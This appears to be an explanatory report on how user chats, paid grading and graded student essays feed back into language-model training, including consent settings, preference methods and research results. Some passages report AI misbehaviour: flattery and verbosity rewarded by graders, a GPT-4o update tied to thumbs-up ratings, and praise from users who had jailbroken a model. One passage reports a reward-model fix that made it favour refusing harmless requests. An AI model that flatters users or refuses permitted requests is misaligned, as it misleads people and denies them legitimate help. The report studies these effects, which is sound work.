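# Data feedback loops in AI training: how graded and user-generated human work is fed back into models

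## What is a data feedback loop, and where does human work enter training?

A data feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI model's outputs shape the data on which developers train that model or a later one. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that change the thing they predict, treats such loops as a special case of retraining in which a model's outputs enter future training sets. For language models, much of the data in the loop is human work. People ask questions, complain about the answers, pick the better of two drafts and mark solutions.

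Developers disclose in outline where human work enters training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate as one of three primary sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, reports sent through feedback buttons, and data from employees' use of internal-only models.

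### One loop, step by step

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives an example. A user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model replies with a full sentence, and the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." If the service logs this exchange, the log contains a request, an answer and a complaint, but no score and no record of what the answer should have been.

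*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to turn such a log into training data. A model picks out the follow-up messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback. A model then uses the feedback to revise the unsatisfactory answer, which in this example would leave the single word YES. The original and the rewrite become a preference pair, meaning two answers to one request with one marked as better. Some follow-ups make an answer worse, so Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that scores lower than the original on an automatic quality measure. Training on the remaining pairs makes the better answer more probable relative to the other one.

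The developer then releases the new model, and people react to it. Fewer of them may complain about padding. Someone who wanted a reason may get only a YES and ask for one, and the developer logs that message for the next round of training.

The user in this story typed six words, and a model wrote both answers in the pair. The user contributed a judgement, which may not apply to anyone else. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) mentions a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The correction is fair for that user, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give a vegan recipe to everyone who asked for pasta.

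### The stages of training

Training starts with **pretraining**, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Anthropic says the text for Claude Opus 5 came to more than 10 trillion tokens. The human work at this stage consists of web pages, reference works, software and forum posts that people mostly wrote for other reasons. Almost none of it includes judgements of a model's output. Developers also add synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. OpenAI's examples are synthetic prompts and multilingual material, which can fill gaps where real data is sparse.

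A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. For example, it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. **Supervised fine-tuning** corrects this by training the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. People used to write most of these answers, but they now come from "humans or existing models", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Lambert gives figures for two models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, primarily human-written. Tülu 3, an open recipe released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million, primarily synthetic.

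In **preference training**, people compare answers instead of writing them, which is easier. A typical screen shows a grader two answers and a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the result to a win for one side. Both answers can be wrong, in which case the pair records only which was less bad.

From many such pairs a developer can train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a score *r* and sets

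P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and to 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. For example, a reward model trained on many graders' preference for a warm reply over a blunt one will give a new warm reply a higher score without a grader present. Another method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

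Preference data works best when it is on-policy, which strictly means that the same version of the model now in training generated the responses. For example, a team might log its current model's answers, have people compare them, and update that model on the result. Lambert notes that practitioners use the term more loosely for data from the current family of models. Each model has its own habits and mistakes, so a complaint about another model's habits may not help the one in training. Kleine Buening and colleagues partly used off-policy data, training small open models on logged conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the replies.

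In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes one or more answers to a request, each answer receives a number called the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can be 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It can also come from a reward model, or from a grader checking the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. One hard rule is that the answer must include exactly five artifacts, and a softer principle is that its language should stimulate curiosity.

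Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. People's work at this stage lies largely upstream of the answers, in the problems, reference solutions, software tests and criteria. Where a program can check the outcome, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, notes that developers often skip preference training entirely. It also gives the limit of the method: reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". That is one reason why worked examples from people who can do a task still have a use after a checker for it exists.

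**Testing** comes last and is not supposed to be training. OpenAI describes experts who talk to each new model before launch, red teamers (people who deliberately attack a model to find its failures), and trials in which a small share of users get the new version while the company tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. But OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* also describes using insights from red-teaming to improve models. Test questions can also slip into training data and inflate later scores, a problem called contamination.

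This order is a simplification. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference training in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, test prompts and reward models. Several 2026 recipes also split training into branches. Lambert describes developers who train separate specialist models, such as for mathematics or coding, and then use them as teachers. The final model writes answers, and the probabilities the specialists assign to each token serve as feedback.

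### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down on a wrong answer. Implicit feedback is a judgement that a developer infers from behaviour. A programmer who keeps a suggested edit probably approves of it, and a user who rephrases the same request probably did not get what they wanted. Lambert's examples include time spent on a page and closing a tab. Such signals can be ambiguous, since people close tabs both when an answer has failed and when it has helped.

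Researchers disagree about whether written complaints are explicit or implicit feedback. Jin and colleagues count corrections and clarifications as explicit and reserve "implicit" for cues like frustration or disengagement. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat follow-up messages in general as implicit, because no label or score comes with them. Judged by the user's intention, "I said YES or NO only" is explicit, even though a model still has to work out what the user objected to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoid the dispute by sorting messages by what the user does: repeats or rephrases, points out an error with a correction, points one out without a correction, asks for clarification, or gives praise. Whether the user includes a correction matters a good deal in practice, because only a correction shows the developer what a better answer would contain.

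### Who does the work

Users, paid graders and domain experts supply much of the human work that responds to models or teaches them directly. Users are the largest group. At OpenAI they are mainly people with personal accounts, because the company excludes business products from training by default (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Paid graders come through outside firms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers on data platforms who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Domain experts, such as mathematicians, programmers or doctors, write and grade material that a general grader could not judge.

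Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists students separately in its training-data summary, so a student who asks a chatbot to check an essay counts as a user. Unlike other users, students often have their work marked by someone who knows the answer, though the mark may be kept only in the school's records and not in the chatbot's log.

| Group | What they produce | Do they know the right answer? | How fast their judgement arrives | Paid? |
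|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Requests, follow-up messages, thumbs, choices between answers, edits kept or undone | They know what they wanted; often not whether a fact is right | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Students | Attempts, drafts and worked solutions, sometimes with a teacher's mark | Usually not yet; the teacher or answer key does | At once from automatic marking, days or weeks from a teacher | Usually not |
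| Paid graders | Rankings, scores, safety judgements, deliberate attacks on the model | Often for tone and instructions, less often for specialist content | Commonly in weekly batches | Yes |
| Domain experts | Hard problems, model solutions, rubrics, detailed corrections | Usually, within their field | Slowly; developers may have to book them weeks ahead | Usually |

Users can judge an answer within seconds, but they asked because they did not know the answer, and experts who could check it are scarce. A sensible developer would use feedback from users to find out where a model disappoints and feedback from experts to find out whether it is right. However, a thumbs-down does not show whether the user disliked the answer or thought it was wrong.

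### Three kinds of loop

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies feedback loops in machine learning generally by their mechanism. For example, a model's decisions can change which people appear in the data, or change the outcome that the model was predicting. For language models, it is more useful to classify loops by where the judgement comes from in each round.

In a **reaction loop**, a developer retrains a model on people's reactions to that model, as in the exchange about water. Each round adds new human judgement about the model's current mistakes. But people can react only to what the model showed them and to what they noticed. They don't complain about errors that look right, and they may give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up it doesn't deserve. Collecting more feedback of the same kind does not fix these problems.

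In a **web loop**, people publish what a model wrote, and another developer's crawler collects it along with everything else. Nobody need have judged the text at all, and the label saying that a model wrote it has usually gone missing. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an early formal version, using the case of a program that tags photographs. The developer starts with *n* examples that people labelled, and each round adds *m* more from people and *k* that the previous model labelled. After *t* rounds the human share of the data is

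(n + tm) / (n + t(m + k)).

If a dataset starts with 1,000 human-labelled photographs, and each round adds 100 labelled by people and 900 labelled by a model, the human share of labels falls to 18% after ten rounds and continues towards 10%. People still supply the photographs here. On the web, a model may write the whole page, so the inputs can drift as well as the labels.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) states that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next language model's predictions equal the distribution of its training text. If 30% of the relevant text gives a wrong date, the next model gives that wrong date 30% of the time, whether people or models wrote the text. Repeated retraining with too little human text risks model collapse, the loss of rare content, variety or accuracy. The useful remedies are therefore to track which text people wrote and to keep enough of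 it in the training data.

In a **grader loop**, people grade a sample of outputs, a developer trains a model on their grades or gives a model a rubric, and this learned grader scores everything afterwards. Developers do this mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts one human preference judgement at a dollar or more, and an AI judgement at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. Human graders make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, but a learned grader that overrates long answers does so every time, and the model in training learns to write long answers. The rule slightly understates human bias, since Lambert also lists verbosity and flattery among the biases that human preference data can pass on, and a learned grader copies those too. The grader also goes out of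 date, because people graded an older model's answers and the new model writes differently. Having people grade the current model's outputs again helps, especially the ones that score suspiciously well.

These loops can run inside one another. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to an update of its GPT-4o model. Users had not seen the answers the model wrote during that training, so presumably a grader had to predict how users would rate them, which would put a grader loop inside a reaction loop.

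## How do users' conversations become training data?

To turn a chatbot conversation into training data, the developer checks the account type and the user's settings, stores the conversation, removes personal details, filters out poor material, and extracts a signal about which answers were good. The developer then trains the model on that signal. Companies describe the early steps in help pages and privacy notices but publish much less about the later ones, so the clearest accounts of those come from researchers who work with public chat logs.

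### Account type and consent

Developers mostly leave business accounts out of training and include personal ones unless the user objects. Anthropic adopted this arrangement late, announcing it in August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. From then on, it would train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allowed it. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

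Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on such data only if users switched the setting on. Wheeler's description is more useful for predicting how much data Anthropic gets, because the new system includes data from users who never look at the setting. The setting remained after a July 2026 revision, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

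The change did not apply to commercial accounts, which include Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and the API (which other companies' software uses to call the model). A student's essay may therefore be usable for training if it is entered through a personal account but not through a school one.

Anthropic may still train on some conversations from users who have opted out. Its page *Is my data used for model training?* lists two main exceptions. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train the models that its safeguards team runs. If a user rates even one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

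OpenAI has the same rule about ratings and the same default. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* states that data sharing is on for Free, Plus and Pro accounts until the user turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting for the wider contents of a user's coding environment. OpenAI can also train on sessions in a Trusted Access programme for sensitive security work when the main setting is off.

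Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity. If it is off and a user sends feedback, Google collects the feedback and the user's last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Under the same notice, users' settings do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

BAA Atlas' *Does Grok train on your data?*, a June 2026 summary, reports that xAI trains its chatbot Grok on users' conversations by default, but that users can switch this off or hold a conversation in Private Chat. A clause in xAI's terms, archived by ConductAtlas, gives logged-in users this choice. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* summarises a 2025 study of six leading US developers, including Meta. All six fed users' inputs back into their models, and some offered no way to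 opt out.

On April 24, 2026, GitHub also began training on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out (GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026)). The data includes suggestions that the programmer accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, and how the programmer moves around a project. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", but it may use private code that Copilot processes while the owner is working on it. Accepted and edited suggestions are good implicit feedback because the programmer has a reason to get the code right. Cursor, a rival coding tool, uses similar signals in a production feedback loop.

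| Company | Does it train on personal accounts? | What can still enter training after an opt-out | What it leaves out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, unless the user declines | Rated conversations; safety-flagged conversations | Work, government and education plans; API; incognito chats |
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Rated conversations; Trusted Access sessions; Codex environments, under their own setting | Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans; API; temporary chats |
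| Google | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Feedback with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data | Temporary chats; audio and live video |
| xAI | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Public posts on X outside the EU, under their own setting | Private Chat |
| GitHub | Yes, since April 2026, unless the user opts out | No exception listed | Business and Enterprise plans; enterprise-owned repositories |

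### Storage and personal details

The consent setting also affects how long a company keeps a conversation. Anthropic normally deletes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. If the user has allowed training, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A chat from 2026 could therefore help train a model in 2031. Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, but it keeps those that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

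Turning the setting off later has limited effect. Anthropic stops using the user's earlier and new chats for training, but it does not remove earlier chats from training runs already in progress or from finished models. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations.

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that, before training, the company separates chats from the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. OpenAI also filters personal information and removes duplicates, which makes a model less likely to repeat its training text. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers see them.

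Removing the user's ID from a chat doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a message that mentions the writer's job, town and illness may still identify them. Removing the ID may also leave the company unable to tell which chats to delete when a user asks. OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account.

Some conversations then go to human reviewers. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and they suggest better ones. A user's request paired with a reviewer's improved answer is the kind of example used in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI may send portions of users' content to service providers for annotation. Users' data and paid graders' data can therefore overlap, since a grader may be marking an answer to a real user's question.

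### How much feedback the logs contain

Most research on the remaining steps uses two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations, and its first widely used release contains over a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, describe WildChat as closer to everyday needs, with longer conversations, and LMSYS as having more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Both logs mostly record people using models from 2023 and 2024, so the complaints in them may differ from those people have now.

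Two counts of feedback in WildChat look incompatible. In Jin and colleagues' study, GPT-4o classified 26.51% of the user messages as retries with feedback and 1.25% as praise. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), another model classified about 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

The two studies use different denominators. Jin and colleagues count all user messages, including opening requests, which make up 27.07% of the total and cannot contain feedback because there is no answer yet. If we exclude these, retries with feedback make up 36% of follow-ups (26.51 / 72.93) and praise makes up 1.7%. Putting both studies on the same base therefore widens the gap, to 36% against 17%.

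Much of the rest probably comes from definitions. Jin and colleagues count any message that refines the task as a retry with feedback. Their instructions to GPT-4o give the example of a user who gets a poem and asks, "Can you make it more rhyme?" Peng and colleagues told their model to accept only strong and explicit evidence, and to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly showed approval or disapproval.

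For instance, one WildChat user asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world, then asked how different social classes in that world saw it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback because it shows what the user wanted covered, but under the stricter rules it would be neutral. Peng and colleagues also used a later release of WildChat and filtered it heavily before counting.

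Liu and colleagues read conversations by hand and found far more feedback. In 34 WildChat conversations, they marked 30 of the 34 second user messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 from the fifth onwards. But these conversations were longer than usual, averaging about six user messages, compared with 2.54 turns across WildChat. People who are still typing after five turns are mostly trying to get something fixed. Jin and colleagues likewise class 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as retries with feedback.

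Automatic counts can miss much of the feedback that hand labelling finds. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on their fully labelled conversations, it found 36% of the feedback. The other two studies used different models, so this figure does not apply directly to them, but it is a reason to treat the reported percentages as approximate. Between a fifth and two-fifths of follow-ups probably contain something a developer could use.

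Praise is rare in all the counts. Satisfied users usually leave without commenting, and so do some users who have given up. Developers therefore learn much more about failures than about successes from written feedback.

Users' praise is not always good evidence either. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. In LMSYS, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Training a model towards every praised answer would reward this behavior. Thumbs-up ratings have a related problem, which became public with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

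### Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up

Jin and colleagues tested two ways to train on WildChat. The first is the rewriting method from the exchange about water, with two additions. In one addition, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small open model being trained, first replaces ChatGPT's answers with its own, because the researchers did not want to train on another developer's outputs. It then revises these answers based on the users' follow-ups. The other addition is a profile of each user. A model reads the user's messages across conversations and lists up to five preferences, such as a preference for step-by-step explanations.

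When Llama's answers replace ChatGPT's, the user's complaint may not fit the new answer. A company that trains on recent logs of its own model would have less of this problem.

The profile partly solves the vegan pasta problem. If it lists the user as vegan, the model can learn that the vegan recipe is better for people with that profile.

Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). The model adjusts itself to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

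loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x,p) / π_ref(y⁺|x,p) ) − log( π(y⁻|x,p) / π_ref(y⁻|x,p) ) ] )

(Jin and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which makes it a quantity to maximise instead of a loss.) The terms are as follows:

- *x* is the conversation so far, *p* is the user's profile, *y⁺* is the rewrite and *y⁻* is the original answer.
- π(y|x,p) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer. π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before training.
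- The log of their ratio measures how far training has moved that answer. It is zero if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- The difference in square brackets is how much more training has favoured the rewrite than the original.
- β sets how strongly that difference counts. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and −log turns that into a penalty, which is large near 0 and almost nothing near 1.

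At the start, both copies of the model are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22 when β = 1. With β = 0.1, the same change raises σ only to 0.53, so the model has to move much further from its starting point to lower the loss by the same amount. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even while the rewrite becomes less likely, as long as the original becomes less likely faster.

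### Rewards based on a user's profile

Jin and colleagues' other method is for the many requests that never get a useful reaction. The model generates 64 candidate answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one, taking the user's profile into account. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates become a preference pair, and training uses the same loss as before. The data is on-policy because the model generates the candidates as it trains.

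The user contributes a real request and a history of other conversations, but no person judges any of the 64 answers. This is therefore a grader loop that also uses some information about the user.

The method also works only if the company can tell which conversations belong to the same person. Anthropic says it does not combine a user's feedback with that user's other conversations, and it separates chats from user IDs before using them. A company with rules like these would have to drop the profile or find another way to group one person's chats.

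### What the users' words added

Jin and colleagues compared each method with a version that left out the user's contribution. In one, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the follow-up. In another, the reward model scored candidates without the profile. The figures below are win rates in percent. For the WildChat column, OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with ChatGPT's original by predicting how the user would rate each. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a general test of instruction following that corrects for answer length.

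| Training | Held-out WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites without the follow-up | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards without a profile | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards with a profile | 51.3 | 77.9 |

The rewriting method gained 19.5 points on WildChat conversations, but 13.8 of those points did not depend on the feedback. Users' follow-up messages added the other 5.7. On AlpacaEval, the follow-ups added half a point and the profile added about one. Most of the improvement therefore comes from ordinary preference training on realistic requests, and what users wrote mainly helps the model serve those users.

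Ten human participants also chose the trained models over the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They did not compare the trained models with the versions that left out the user's contribution, so this result does not show that people would notice its absence.

The paper's result on reasoning needs more care because no real users took part. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. No public log has real users correcting hard reasoning, so Jin and colleagues built conversations from PRM800K, a dataset in which human labellers had marked each step of a model's mathematical solutions as right or wrong. They took 10,000 flawed solutions and had a simulated user point to the first bad step, with comments like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error."

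The simulated user never supplies the right answer, which Jin and colleagues see as realistic. But it is always given the location of the first mistake, which a labeller had already found. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a hard problem usually does not know where the first mistake is. The experiment also did not test the model rewriting its solutions without this hint, so some of the gain may come from extra practice on mathematics. The experiment is better evidence for the value of graded solutions than of chat logs.

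Simulated users can also mislead by being clearer and more cooperative than real users, which makes the task easier. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o succeeded in 74.6% of simulated coding and mathematics conversations when an ordinary assistant model played the user, but in only 57.4% when a model trained to write like real users played the role. The experiment used simulated users to test a model, not to train one.

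Liu and colleagues tested the value of real feedback more directly, with less encouraging results. They took WildChat and LMSYS conversations in which the user had complained, and asked GPT-4o-mini for a better answer. The prompt contained either the original request alone or the request with the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers.

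On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, the complaint helped in three of four cases. Vicuna trained on WildChat scored 6.86 with it and 6.38 without it. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, the complaint hurt in all four. Vicuna scored 23.4 with it and 28.0 without it, while its score before any training was 26.0. Mistral's score dropped from 51.7 to 31.8.

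Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the actual instructions less closely. This is plausible because the new answer contains things the user asked for only later. For example, if someone asks for a summary and then asks for it in French, the model learns to reply in French to a request that didn't include that instruction.

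The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Liu and colleagues had their models imitate the new answers, whereas Jin and colleagues used pairs, which worked better than imitation in their own tests. Jin and colleagues also used profiles and much stricter filters, but they too found that the user's words added almost nothing on general benchmarks. A follow-up message is good evidence of what one person wanted, but it says little about how to answer a hard question.

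### What filtering changes

Raw logs contain a lot of material that is unsuitable for training. Naous and colleagues removed near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations, which reduced them by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336. Jin and colleagues removed many near-identical requests for image prompts. They also dropped users with more than 100 conversations, because these accounts often turned out to be programs, and users with fewer than three, because they had left too little to build a profile from.

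Filtering the pairs mattered even more. With filtering, Jin and colleagues' rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the WildChat evaluation and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it. A reward model does much of this filtering, so a large part of the benefit depends on an automated judgment of which users' feedback to trust.

The filters also discard good feedback. One keeps a pair only if the rejected answer has a length of at least 1,878, on the theory that vague requests get short answers. The one-sentence reply about whether water is wet would fail that test, even though the complaint about it was clear. Another filter drops pairs in which the rewrite scores far above the original, which may remove ambiguous requests but also removes the cases where the feedback helped most.

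Peng and colleagues used filtered reactions to train a reward model instead of training on the old answers. They sorted users' follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral ones, which left about 186,000 examples labeled from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the chances that an answer deserves a label above 1, above 2 and above 3, then adds them to 1 to get a score. If the chances are 95%, 70% and 10%, the score is 2.75.

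They then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it wrote fresh answers during training and the reward model scored them, but only to 58.6 when it trained on answers collected beforehand. This fits the general finding that preference data works best when it is on-policy, and suggests that old chat logs are more useful for training a reward model than as examples to copy.

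Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a model look for such complaints and correct their labels. This changed only about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data, but it raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred a correct refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

However, the fix lowered the reward model's accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected model therefore favours refusing these requests more often. A few hundred labels were enough to shift the balance between helping and refusing a long way in either direction, and users' complaints alone do not show what that balance should be.

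Filtering can also replace the user's judgement with a model's. Because praise was scarce, Peng and colleagues relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive when they closely resembled a nearby positive message. They checked 20 examples by hand and agreed with 90%. Their labelling instructions also let the model mark a user as pleased or displeased based on the quality of the answer when the user's message is unclear, so some labels may record the model's assessment of the answer instead of the user's reaction.

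Both groups got better results when the same amount of data came from more users. Jin and colleagues compared 1,268 users with ten, and Peng and colleagues increased the number of users tenfold when training reward models. This favours companies with large consumer services and gives them a reason to use conversations for training by default.

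## How does students' graded work enter training?

A graded essay comes with a judgement from a teacher or examiner, who usually knows more about the task than a chatbot's users do. Graded work can reach a model through collections that researchers and exam boards release or license, chatbots that students use, and corrections that teachers make in grading or tutoring software. Public evidence is strongest for the collections. Companies that run chatbots and classroom software publish terms about what they may do with student data, but very little about which data they have used.

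### Collections of graded work

The best-known collection is PERSUADE, which contains 25,996 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Its makers chose them from about 600,000 essays provided by eight organisations and states (Smith, 2025, *Improving Student Writing Through AI*). A team of 24 writing teachers labelled the parts of each argument, such as claims, evidence and rebuttals. Trained raters also scored each essay from 1 to 6. They did not see each other's scores, and a third rater settled disagreements (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026, *Content vs. Form*).

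Smith reports that companies, including Google, have used PERSUADE to develop algorithms, but does not name any product. So we know that companies train on graded student work, but not whether any particular chatbot was trained on these essays.

Sources give different licences for PERSUADE. The Learning Agency's *Datasets* lists it under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. *ArguLens* (2026), which describes an essay-scoring system built on PERSUADE, gives a non-commercial licence. The Learning Agency maintains the dataset, so its listing deserves more weight, but that listing counts only 14,000 essays and may describe a different release.

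Cambridge's terms are much stricter. Write & Improve is a free website that marks essays by English learners. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024* (2024) offers researchers 23,000 essays from the site, including early drafts. The licence forbids using them to train, test or improve a commercial product, even indirectly. Researchers also need written consent to release a model trained on the essays, and they may not enter them into a commercial chatbot service that keeps data for training. These terms don't bind Cambridge itself.

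| Collection | Size | Grades | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 25,996 essays | Scores from 1 to 6; labelled parts of arguments | Listed as CC BY 4.0, elsewhere described as non-commercial |
| ASAP 2.0, an extension of PERSUADE | 24,728 essays | One overall score per essay | CC BY |
| Write & Improve Corpus | 23,000 essays and drafts by 766 learners | A level of English for each final draft; corrected errors in first and final drafts | Non-commercial research and education only |
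| University of Michigan papers | 829 papers | All had earned an A | Free to academics; offered to AI companies for $12,595 |

The Michigan papers became controversial in February 2024, when Susan Zhang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, shared an advertisement she had received on LinkedIn. The seller offered the papers and 85 hours of recorded lectures, discussions and interviews for training language models. The price for both was $25,000, according to Gizmodo's *University of Michigan Says It’s Not Selling Student Data to AI Companies*.

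The University of Michigan replied that a new outside vendor had sent out inaccurate information and that it had told the vendor to stop. It said that no sale had taken place and that student data "was not and has never been for sale". The university told The Daily Beast (*Is the University of Michigan Is Selling Student Data to Train AI?*) that the students had volunteered their work under signed consent, in studies from 1997–2000 and 2006–2007, and that the files contained no names. 404 Media's *University of Michigan Sells Recordings of Study Groups and Office Hours* reports that the vendor, Catalyst Research Alliance, later took down the offer.

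In *Student Data is the New Oil*, Vee says the material is almost certainly two public research collections, MICUSP and MICASE. A sample transcript carried a note that commercial users had to buy a licence, so some form of paid access seems to have existed before the advertisement. Vee also listened to one of the original consent talks. The researchers said the recordings were for research and teaching and let people withdraw, but they did not mention putting the recordings on the web. Vee thinks they did nothing wrong, and that nobody who agreed in 1999 could have had language models in mind. The case is good evidence that someone tried to sell student work to AI developers, but there is no evidence that a developer bought it.

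### From a grade to a label

Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, use essay grades as labels, the answers a model should learn to give. For most of their models, they replace the part that predicts words with a small layer that has one output for each possible score. The model reads an essay and gives each score a probability. If the human grader gave the essay a 4, training raises the probability of a 4.

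For the chatbot model Llama, each training example is instead a request containing the rubric and the essay, with the score as the reply. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the correct answer is a single number.

Both methods train a model to grade writing rather than to write better. A developer would gain little by using school essays to improve a model's own writing, whether by training on the highest-scoring essays or by pairing a 5 with a 2 on the same topic, because current models already write more polished prose than most 13-year-olds. Student grades are more useful for teaching a model to judge writing and explain what is wrong with it. Corrections help more with this than scores do because they show exactly where the problem is, as when an annotator changes a learner's "She go to school" to "She goes to school."

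### How well do graders agree?

The usual measure of agreement between graders is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones and adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance. For *n* score levels,

QWK = 1 − Σ(W × O) / Σ(W × E), where W = (i − j)² / (n − 1)².

O is the number of essays that got score *i* from one grader and *j* from the other. E is the number we would expect if each grader kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

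Suppose two graders score ten essays from 1 to 3, and each gives three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. One-level disagreements have a weight of 0.25, and two-level disagreements have a weight of 1. If the graders agree on six essays and differ by one level on the other four, their weighted disagreement is 4 × 0.25 = 1. By chance, we would expect 4.8 one-level disagreements and 1.8 two-level ones, for a weighted disagreement of (4.8 × 0.25) + 1.8 = 3. QWK is therefore 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

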